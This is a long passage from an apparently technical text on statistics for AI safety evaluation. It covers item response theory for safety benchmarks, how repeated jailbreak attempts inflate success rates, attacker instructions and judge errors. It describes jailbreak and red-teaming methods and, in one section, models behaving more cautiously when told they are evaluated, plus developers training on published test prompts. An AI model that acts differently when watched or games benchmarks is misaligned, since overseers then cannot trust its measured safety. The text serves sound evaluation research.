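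Economists use the model to explain why wages vary. In US earnings data for 2007 to 2013, differences between workers accounted for 59% of the variance and differences between firms for 10%. A further 13% came from the tendency of high-wage workers to work for high-paying firms. An evaluator could similarly estimate how much of the variance in attack results comes from differences between attackers, how much comes from differences between models, and whether skilled attackers concentrate on robust models.

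The estimated correlation may be wrong if few people provide links. When the model overestimates a firm's effect, it tends to underestimate the effects of that firm's workers, which creates a spurious negative correlation. Bonhomme and colleagues show German data in which the estimated correlation was low or negative in small samples and clearly positive in large ones. In attack data, the error would go the other way, because the model subtracts robustness from skill. If a target's estimated robustness is too high, its attackers will look too skilled, so skilled attackers will seem to prefer robust targets even if they don't. Bonhomme and colleagues recommend removing random subsets of the workers who changed jobs and checking whether the estimate changes. Evaluators could do the same with attackers who tried several targets.

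### Attackers who choose, stop and learn

The wage model allows able workers to prefer high-paying firms, but it assumes that people don't change jobs for reasons related to the noise term. Bonhomme and colleagues call this assumption controversial. For attack data, the assumption means that attackers may choose a target because it is weak, but not because they personally have an advantage against it.

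Suppose every attacker breaks A 50% of the time. Against C, half of them have a useful trick and succeed 73% of the time, while the others succeed 27% of the time. If everyone attacks both targets, the success rate is 50% against each. If only the attackers with the trick attack C, C looks one unit less robust than A. Estimating each attacker's skill doesn't correct this, because the two groups do equally well against A. Assigning targets would prevent it, as long as people attack the targets they are assigned.

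Stopping after a success causes a different distortion. Someone with a 10% chance per attempt may succeed on the first try, for a success rate of 100%, or on the twentieth, for a rate of 5%. These rates average 26% over many such people. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives the correct 10% if everyone is equally skilled. If skill varies, weaker attackers need more attempts and so contribute more of the total. For example, if equal numbers of experts and novices attack B until they succeed, the experts need 2 attempts on average and the novices 8.4. The raw success rate is then 19%, compared with 31% if both groups had made the same number of attempts.

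The gap between targets can still be estimated if everyone keeps attacking both until they succeed. An attacker's expected number of failures before the first success is e^(r − s), so the expected number of failures on B is e times that on A, regardless of the mix of skills. But real attackers often give up. A joint model can allow for people who quit after ten failures, because those failures are in the records, but not for people who quit because they privately know that their next attempt would fail. The records then lack failures that would have occurred, so the target looks weaker than it is.

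When attackers learn between attacks, the order of targets affects the estimated gap in robustness. Suppose attackers gain 0.5 in skill between their first and second target. If they all start with A, counting those who broke only one target gives a gap of 0.5 instead of 1. If they all start with B, the estimate is 1.5. An organiser can randomise the order, calculate the gap separately for each order and average the two to get the correct gap of 1.

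Longer contests may need a separate skill estimate for each attacker each week. Similarly, Macrì Demartino and colleagues use national football teams' attacking and defending strengths from one year as the starting point for the next year's. This limits how far the estimates jump when a team plays few matches. Weekly skills are easier to estimate if attackers try several targets each week. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a study of bank lending that could estimate separate effects for each period because companies borrow from several banks at once.

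Even then, no success rate changes if every skill and every robustness rises by 1 from one week to the next. Similarly, the football model can't show whether all teams improved together, because it makes their strengths add up to zero each season. Keeping the targets unchanged during a contest solves this problem for attackers, because changes in the targets then can't cause a general rise in success rates.

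## Item response theory in safety benchmarks

People who attack models choose their targets, learn as they go and give up, which complicates the estimates. A safety benchmark avoids these problems by sending the same prompts to every model. A judge decides whether each response is safe, and the result is usually reported as the percentage judged safe. Item response theory also estimates the properties of each prompt. In 2026, two research groups applied it to widely used safety benchmarks.

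### What difficulty and discrimination add

Both groups used the two-parameter model, which gives each prompt a difficulty and a slope (its discrimination). "Ability" here means the tendency to give whatever response the benchmark rewards, so it is robustness only if the prompts are attacks.

The amount that one response reveals about a model's ability depends on the slope a and the chance p of a safe response:

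information = a² × p(1 − p)

A prompt with a slope of 2 provides 1 unit of information about a model that handles it safely half of the time. A prompt with a slope of 0.5 provides 0.06 units, so 16 of them provide about as much information as one steep prompt. But the steep prompt provides only 0.07 units about a model whose ability is two points above the prompt's difficulty, because that model is 98% likely to respond safely. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 25 responses that each provide 1 unit give a standard error of 0.2.

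Adaptive testing uses this formula to pick the next prompt. The program starts with an average ability estimate for the model and sends the prompt that is most informative at that level. It then updates the estimate based on the response and repeats, so a safe response usually leads to a harder prompt. Models get different prompts, but their results are comparable because each prompt's difficulty and slope are already known.

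*Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on questions with different slopes. Takayama and Shimizu found an example in the government and politics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Models with similar average results formed separate bands of estimated ability, and most models in the upper band derived from Mistral's. The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted each question by its slope, because the two-parameter model in effect scores models by that weighted average. In a safety benchmark, failing a prompt that separates models sharply therefore lowers a model's estimated ability more than failing one that doesn't, regardless of which failure would do more harm.

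### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, sent 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to 192 chat models. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, one tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, and others test whether it is truthful or how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores, looking for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

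One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that defined them:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlations between abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench; −0.67 to −0.77 between these two and OR-Bench-Hard |
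| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also tended to refuse more of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which look harmful but are harmless. A developer can therefore raise a model's average score on most of the harmful-request benchmarks by making it refuse more of everything. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01.

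OR-Bench-Hard rewards the opposite behavior from several of the other benchmarks, so their scores partly cancel out in an average of all eight. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, 25 random prompts recovered the full ranking better, with the correlation rising from 0.65 to 0.82. Reversing the score made the average easier to measure, but not necessarily a better measure of safety, because the reversed score gives models credit for refusing harmless requests.

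The third factor is less certain than the first two. Some of the statistical criteria favour two factors, and the researchers consider only "at least two" a robust conclusion. The third factor may also partly reflect the judges. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, so the abilities they measure could be correlated because their judges make the same kind of mistake. The factor names also need some caution, because Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests yet ended up in the truthfulness factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the patterns they found, not as validated traits.

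### How much shorter a test can be

The same team built three fixed tests of 25 prompts each, one per factor, which together use less than 2% of the suite. On models the team had not used to choose the prompts, the tests' error was lower than that of 25 random prompts by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and 3% for contextual harm. The refusal test's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, compared with 0.90 for random prompts.

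On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen prompts gave 18% to 34% lower error than ten random ones, and used 97% to 99% fewer prompts than the full benchmarks. Most of that reduction comes from redundancy in the benchmarks, though, since ten random prompts save just as much. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, random selection needed about 55 prompts to match 25 adaptive ones, which is a fairer measure of what adaptive selection contributes. With 50 prompts, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

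Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, looked for the number of adaptively chosen prompts that would reproduce a benchmark's ranking with a correlation of 0.90:

| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation with as many random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
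| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000) |

The savings range from 80% on SimpleSafety to 99.9% on AIR-Bench. On HarmBench, random selection worked as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 after 3,000.

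A correlation of 0.90 is possible even when many models are ranked slightly out of order. Each test ranked ten models, and if every model swapped places with a neighbour, the correlation would still be 0.94. Short tests like these can sort models into rough groups or detect a large change during training, but they can't determine which of two similar models is safer.

Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates separate models whose raw scores are all close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely to over 95% of prompts, and their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the log-odds scale. On 1,000 prompts, a score of 95.7% (43 failures) and a score of 99.9% (1 failure) differ by 3.8 in log-odds. The log-odds value for the 99.9% score is also very imprecise, because one more failure would lower it by about 0.7.

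### Too few models

Each model is one test-taker, and estimating a prompt's difficulty and slope takes many test-takers. Human exams often have thousands. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 models for SafetyBench and set ten aside for testing, which left 19 to estimate the difficulty and slope of each of 11,435 prompts. The small number of models may partly explain why adaptive selection did so badly there.

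With few models, some prompts will separate the safer ones from the rest perfectly by chance. The best-fitting slope for such a prompt is infinite, as is the best-fitting robustness for a target that nobody has broken. Selecting the steepest prompts makes the problem worse because it favours those whose slopes are steep by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models in half, finding the 25 steepest prompts in one half, and re-estimating their slopes in the other. On average, the prompts kept only 28% of their original slope on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors that discourage extreme values, they kept 68% and 76%.

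*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares four estimation methods across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six AI benchmarks. Classical methods can become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Faster methods can produce unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual prompts when there are few models or when the models' abilities don't follow a normal distribution. Both situations are common in AI evaluation, where a handful of developers may release clusters of similar models.

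Spagliardi and colleagues fitted their model with py-irt, a program that uses one of the fast methods. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found py-irt substantially less accurate than the competing methods and left it out of the tests on real benchmarks. The rankings in the safety study may still be fine, since they closely match the raw scores, but the individual slopes deserve less trust.

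Large samples of models can give very stable estimates of question difficulty. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated difficulties separately from two random groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99. However, the 1,000 models included only 50 combinations of model family and size, so both groups contained close relatives of the same models. The difficulties are therefore stable for that population, but different questions could still be hard for a new family of models.

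This limit applies to every calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a new setting needs its own calibration, and that their short tests may not stay informative for future models. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise hold that a prompt's difficulty and slope depend on both the prompt and the tested models.

### Getting more from each response

Evaluators with few models can compensate by recording more than a yes-or-no result. For some models, they can record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer on a multiple-choice question. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, which began with yes-or-no results from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 more models improved the question estimates slightly more than adding yes-or-no results from another 100.

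However, mixing the two kinds of data can shift the scale. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards, one with probabilities and one with yes-or-no results. The yes-or-no results tended to give higher ability estimates. Rounding explains a good part of this, because a model that gives the correct answer a 60% probability gets 0.6 on one leaderboard and usually a full point on the other. In attack data, the rough equivalent of a probability is the share of successes when an evaluator sends the same prompt to the same target several times. Repeating the prompt reduces the noise in each result, but Takayama and Shimizu stress that repeated queries don't add independent test-takers.

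### Finding bad labels and changed models

Fitted item response models can also reveal errors in a benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with the official answer, which meant the answer was probably wrong. An AI model that reviewed the judgments of several others found that the official answer was wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the wrong official answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen those answers in training, or its developers may have optimised it too closely for these benchmarks.

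Another audit, *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), examined 41,871 questions from 11 popular benchmarks and found a wide range of problems, including signs that models had trained on the questions and questions that had become too easy. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) criticizes this analysis for relying on single best estimates with no measure of uncertainty, which makes it hard to know how much of the pattern is real.

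Safety benchmarks also contain bad labels. Stanford AIMS Lab mentions a prompt set that classifies a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful, so a model that sensibly answers it counts as unsafe. Both 2026 safety studies restricted slopes to positive values, so their IRT models can't represent a prompt on which better language models do worse. They would give such a prompt a shallow slope and rarely select it, but they wouldn't flag it as mislabeled.

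Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used their statistical model to look for suspicious behaviour in the models being tested. They told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made them look safer than they normally are. When a model was cautious only on certain prompts, its results formed an improbable pattern, such as handling hard prompts safely while failing easy ones. A statistic based on such patterns detected 90% to 97% of these cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. It detected only 35% of cases in which the model was more cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with higher ability. Comparing the model with its own earlier ability detected 84% of those cases. Models trained to hide the change could be harder to detect.

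The same comparison can detect when a target has changed but kept its name. In the study, one model's responses disagreed with those from two months earlier on 34% of TruthfulQA prompts, compared with about 2% when the researchers simply repeated the test. Evaluators who want to treat a target as unchanged between two attack contests could run a check like this first.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

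Joint estimation also works with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to compare models' general capabilities. The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the two-parameter formula, replacing the attacker's skill with the model's capability and the target's robustness with the benchmark's difficulty. In the paper, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o has 1.77. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, the predicted scores would be 79% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o.

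Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings. Old and new models often have no benchmark in common, because old models would score near zero on recent benchmarks and new models would score near 100% on older ones. Chains of other models and benchmarks connect them, just as shared attackers connect targets. To keep these connections strong, they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

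Fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark sets the zero and unit of the scale. The public index instead sets them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The index uses 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*), and its current version uses Bayesian modelling to show uncertainty (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

The index has some of the same problems as attack data. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think that the estimated difficulties are too high, and the estimates are certainly imprecise. Robustness estimates for very robust targets have the same problem. A single capability number also misses specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

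*Frontier Lag* notes that, for the index, Epoch AI uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings, such as different amounts of thinking time. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but it would be risky to copy for measuring robustness, because the index would use each target's safest configuration while attackers look for the weakest.

Ho and colleagues also checked the index against a separate measure, the length of task a model can complete, based on the time people need for it. A formula fitted to about 60% of the models predicted this length for the remaining models and explained 85% of the variance. Neither safety study includes a comparable test of whether a model's ability on fixed prompts predicts how often people's attacks on it succeed.

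### From fixed prompts to skilled attackers

A model's robustness to a fixed set of prompts is likely to differ from its robustness to skilled attackers, who respond to refusals by changing their approach. Adaptive testing doesn't solve this because it only selects from existing prompts. It also prefers prompts with about a 50% chance of success, which are the most informative, while an attacker who knew the same success rates would always send the prompt with the highest one.

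An ability estimate averages over prompts, so it can hide the one weakness an attacker needs. Suppose two targets each fail 4 of 400 prompts with equal difficulties and slopes. The first target's failures are unrelated, but the second's all involve the same method of attack. The two targets get the same ability estimate, but a skilled attacker who discovers the second target's weakness may be able to use it for every goal.

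Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model got the same result, because such prompts can't help to rank models. This is standard practice and makes sense for ranking, but it leaves prompts that break every model out of the estimates. These are among the most worrying prompts and are what a red team hopes to find, so evaluators should report them separately.

Published prompts can also end up in training data. Suppose a target has robustness 0 and every prompt in a test has strength 0, so half of all attempts succeed. The developer then trains the target to resist 99% of attempts that use half of the prompts, and its resistance to everything else stays the same. The target now resists 74.5% of attempts overall, and its estimated robustness rises to about 1.1, although it is no better at resisting new attacks. Very short tests are especially vulnerable because a developer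 needs to train on only a few dozen prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their 75-prompt tests, which makes them easy to use but also lets developers train on them.

### A bank of attack prompts

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook proposes a reusable bank of attack prompts. Experts and AI models would write the prompts, following a plan for which types of attack and levels of difficulty to cover. Evaluators would then run every prompt on a reference group of models to estimate each prompt's strength and slope. To test a new model, they would use 30 to 50 adaptively chosen prompts and report a robustness estimate with a standard error. Other evaluations could draw evenly from all types of attack or concentrate on hard prompts of one type.

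AI-written prompts would need a separate check before evaluators add them to the bank. The textbook suggests pairing 20 to 50 of them with human-written prompts on the same content and comparing the estimated difficulties. If the correlation is above 0.8, evaluators can correct for any constant difference in difficulty and use the AI-written prompts. A low correlation would mean the AI-written prompts measure something else. The later steps use human judgments to correct an AI judge's results and add prediction intervals for each type of attack.

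The item response model and the adaptive procedure are well established in educational testing, but the textbook demonstrates them for attacks only in simulation. It generates artificial models on the assumption that adversarial robustness is only weakly related to ordinary ability, and then shows that adversarial and ordinary prompts measure different traits. It also simulates the comparison between AI-written and human-written prompts, including the noise that separates good prompts from bad ones. Its estimate of the savings from adaptive selection comes from ordinary testing. The two safety studies provide some real evidence of such savings, but their results varied a lot between benchmarks.

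The textbook acknowledges that a bank becomes less useful as developers train models to resist known attacks, and it compares the problem to keeping exam questions secure. Another chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, covers hiding test questions and replacing them over time. An evaluator could also keep half of the bank secret and estimate each target's robustness separately on each half. If a target did much better on the public half than other targets of similar robustness, its developer had probably trained it on those prompts. Even the secret half would measure only resistance to existing prompts, so live attackers would still need to supply new ones.

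## Attempt limits, instructions and judging errors

Live attackers can supply attacks that no bank of prompts contains. Their success rate depends on their skill and the target's robustness, but also on how many tries they get at each goal, what instructions they follow and which replies the judge counts as harmful. A statistical model that omits these last three factors will include their effects in its estimates of skill or robustness.

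Chouldechova and colleagues use the term "threat model" for the success criterion, goals and attack conditions that a success rate is supposed to represent. They argue that two success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare ("conceptual coherence") and measure those quantities accurately ("measurement validity"). Unequal numbers of attempts undermine coherence, and judging errors undermine validity.

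### One try against 392 tries

Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on a version of Llama 2. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues checked how each number came about. Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies per prompt, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG drew a single reply. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

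1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

So the method with the higher rate could easily have been no better per try, or even worse. A fair comparison would have given both methods the same number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repeated tries without an attack method. They sent 160 unmodified prompts to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each and counted a prompt as successful if any of the 50 replies was judged a success. The success rate was 0.83. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the prompts, had reported 0.88 for the best of 17 attack methods against the same model with about 50 tries, and under 0.6 for most of the others. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the methods apparently did worse than repeating the unmodified prompts.

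In the skill-minus-robustness formula, extra tries have the same effect as extra skill. When success is rare, k tries multiply the odds of achieving a goal by about k, which adds ln k to the log-odds. Ten tries add 2.3 and 392 tries add about 6, while the experts and novices in the earlier examples were only 2 units apart. An analyst who records one result per goal and ignores the number of tries could therefore mistake a novice who made many tries for someone far better than the experts. Similarly, a target that received more tries than another would look less robust by a similar amount.

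### How success grows with more tries

For a single prompt with a chance p per try, the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Averages over many prompts behave differently. In this example, half of the prompts have a 10% chance per try and half have a 0.1% chance:

| Tries per prompt | Easy prompts broken | Hard prompts broken | All prompts broken | Prediction from the average chance |
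|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The last column assumes that every prompt has the average chance of breaking, about 5%. This is accurate for one try but badly wrong for a hundred, because by then the easy prompts have all broken and only the hard ones are left.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real attacks. They analysed repeated attacks on several well-known models using 159 prompts. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. For most models, though, the average across prompts followed a power law. Once most prompts had broken, the share still unbroken fell roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.5, cutting that share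 to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law comes from prompts with a tiny chance of success on each try. It appears when the distribution of single-try success chances follows a power law near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. Llama 3 8B was an exception consistent with this explanation. Every prompt broke it within the permitted number of tries, so it had no long tail of prompts that almost never succeed, and attack failures fell faster than a power law.

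This makes it possible to predict the effect of many tries from a few. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its shape from the number of successes on each prompt. One of its two parameters, α, controls how quickly the unbroken share falls:

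share unbroken after N tries ≈ share unbroken after n tries × (n / N)^α

If 40% of prompts are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method that used each prompt's observed success rate as its true rate was off by 12 points, because it treated any prompt without a success in 100 tries as unbreakable. When Feng and colleagues also varied the number of tries randomly between prompts, as happens in real records, the errors grew but stayed well below those of the simpler method.

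They also found that the better attack method can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, text augmentation did worse than another method, ADV-LLM, on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, text augmentation had broken 93% of the prompts, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A single skill value for each method, fitted to one result per goal, could not describe both the single-try and 1,000-try results.

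Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent is not fixed. In tests on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and up to 400 prompts, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. Biroli's alternative assumes that success chances are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution. When fitted to at most 100 tries and extended to 10,000, it typically predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of 1.2 on two Qwen models, while the Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

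Biroli also explains why some researchers have seen the curve turn exponential at very large numbers of tries. A finite set of prompts has a hardest one, and once it is the only prompt left, the curve follows that prompt's exponential decline.

The two methods were about equally accurate up to 300 tries on the smaller Qwen model, but their accuracy diverged within a few hundred tries on the larger one. Most of Biroli's attacks needed access to the model's internals, unlike those of Feng and colleagues, although a check with an attack that only changes the text gave a similar pattern. A tenfold extrapolation therefore looks reasonable with either method, but a hundredfold one depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

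### Modelling each attempt

The safest approach is to keep every attempt as its own row and let the chance of success vary between prompts:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s − r − d + u

The formula now has a random effect u in addition to skill, robustness and the goal's difficulty. All tries with the same prompt and target share the same u. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook also uses the varied difficulty of prompts to explain why so many of them have success chances close to zero.

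When success is rare, p is approximately e^(s − r − d + u), so if u is normally distributed, p is approximately log-normal. The log-normal distribution did better than the Beta distribution in Biroli's tests. An ordinary random-effects model should therefore predict fairly well how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts, without a separate theory of repeated attacks.

The spread of u matters as much as the average. A target that loses 2% of attempts on every goal has the same overall loss rate as one that loses 20% on a tenth of the goals and never fails on the rest. But after 100 tries at each goal, attackers will have achieved about 87% of the goals on the first target and only 10% on the second. A single robustness value can't represent this difference, so evaluators should also report predicted success at several numbers of tries.

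Some logs contain only one result per goal. The analyst can still use them if they include the number of tries k, because the probability of a recorded success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, averaged over u. If k is missing, the analyst cannot recover it from the rest of the data, and k will vary widely if paid red-teamers decide for themselves when to move on.

People also learn between tries, so their p rises. The studies of repeated attacks instead drew each try independently. Adding a term that grows with the attempt number can account for learning.

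### Instructions to attackers

Attackers given the same time and number of attempts may still work from very different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some gave attackers a single line of instructions, while others gave them several hundred words with worked examples or definitions of harm.

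The researchers then tested the effect of instructions on an AI attacker. Starting from five templates that real organisations had written for people, they produced 45 instruction sets, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. One model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set, and each attack went to five targets. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results:

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate per attack |
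|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Instructions with and without worked examples differ by 0.5 in log-odds. However, the template determined whether a set of instructions had examples or definitions, and there were only five templates, so some other feature of the templates could explain the difference. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail, and they call the other evidence observational. When a frontier model was used as the attacker, the main patterns recurred and success rates were higher overall.

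Their mixed model gives each target, kind of harm and template its own baseline in log-odds. The variance of these baselines was 0.074 for targets, 0.046 for kinds of harm and 0.021 for templates. An increase of one standard deviation in the baseline therefore multiplies the odds of success by 1.31 for targets, 1.24 for kinds of harm and 1.16 for templates. The template figures exclude the effects of examples and definitions, which the model estimates separately. Length, detail, examples and definitions together explained 6.2% of the variation in results, and adding the three sets of baselines raised this to 10.1%.

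Feffer and colleagues conclude that choices in the instructions account for nearly as much variation as the choice of target. This may be true of their five targets, but those targets were very similar in their robustness to this attacker. In the Gray Swan contest, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 2.9 in log-odds, more than ten times the standard deviation across the five targets. Five targets and three kinds of harm are also too few to estimate a variance well.

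Whether instructions count as part of an attacker's skill depends partly on what they change. An instruction to pursue a different harm changes the goal, so its effect belongs in d. Wording, length and examples are harder to classify. For an automated attacker, the simplest choice is to count the model and its instructions together as one attacker, just as a target includes its filters and settings. GLM-4.7-Flash with worked examples would then be a different attacker from GLM-4.7-Flash without them. If an analyst treated the two as the same attacker and used that attacker to link two evaluations, a change in instructions could look like a change of 0.5 in the targets' robustness.

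How to treat the briefing given to human attackers depends on what the evaluation should predict. Criminals don't receive the evaluator's briefing, so a contractor's results with a very good briefing may overstate what a similar person would achieve without it. When everyone in an evaluation gets the same briefing, the data can't separate its effect from skill, but this doesn't distort comparisons between targets if the briefing helps equally against all of them. To measure the effect, an evaluator can randomly assign different briefings and add a term for each one to the formula.

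One term per briefing won't be enough if a briefing's effect depends on the target. Against GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions but about 5% when the instructions named something more specific. Feffer and colleagues attribute the drop to strong refusals of severe, explicitly named harms. By this explanation, Mistral's smaller models had no comparable safeguards to trigger, so the same change in instructions could alter the gap between the targets.

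### How judging errors change the rate

Let α be the true success rate. A judge records a success either by recognising a real one or by mistaking a failure for one. The chance of recognising a real success is the true positive rate (TPR), and the chance of mistaking a failure for a success is the false positive rate (FPR). The expected recorded rate is

recorded rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still make one look safer. Both targets, here called D and E, have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The recorded rates of 60% and 46% imply the following error rates:

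| Target | True rate | TPR | FPR | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| E | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |

A model fitted to the recorded results would estimate that E is about 0.57 units more robust, and more data would only narrow the uncertainty around that estimate. Judging errors do differ between models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe reply that two judges often mistook for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

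Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same replies from two Llama models. Under the GCG attack, one of the researchers read all 1,040 replies and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference well within chance. Six of the judges also put the two models within a percentage point of each other. The other two disagreed about which was weaker:

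| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Apparent robustness of Llama 3 relative to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% | −0.2 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | +0.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | −0.8 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the reader considered harmless. Nearly all were refusals, many in response to requests about bombs or weapons. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. That gap was an error, so statistical significance here does not show that a gap is real.

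The success rate from a single judge depends on the score that counts as a success. When Wan and colleagues had a language model score replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. In a fitted model, that change of cutoff would look like an increase of 1.3 log-odds units in every target's robustness.

### Measuring and correcting a judge's errors

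Estimating a judge's error rates requires replies labelled by people. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdicts of three people on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Together with its overall accuracy, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 16%. Three small language models used as judges flagged only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful replies. Gao had not tuned their prompts, so better prompts might have improved their results.

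These error rates don't necessarily carry over to other data. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier recognised only 27 of 48 successes (56%) but wrongly flagged 6 of 992 failures (0.6%). The two studies used different replies and different human standards, so applying one study's error rates to the other would give a badly wrong correction.

The usual correction solves the equation for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it in this form, apart from notation:

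estimated true rate = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For target D, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, and target E's own error rates also give 0.50. If the analyst saves money by averaging the judge's error rates over both targets, the estimates become 62% for D and 38% for E, so the correction widens a false gap of 14 points to 23.
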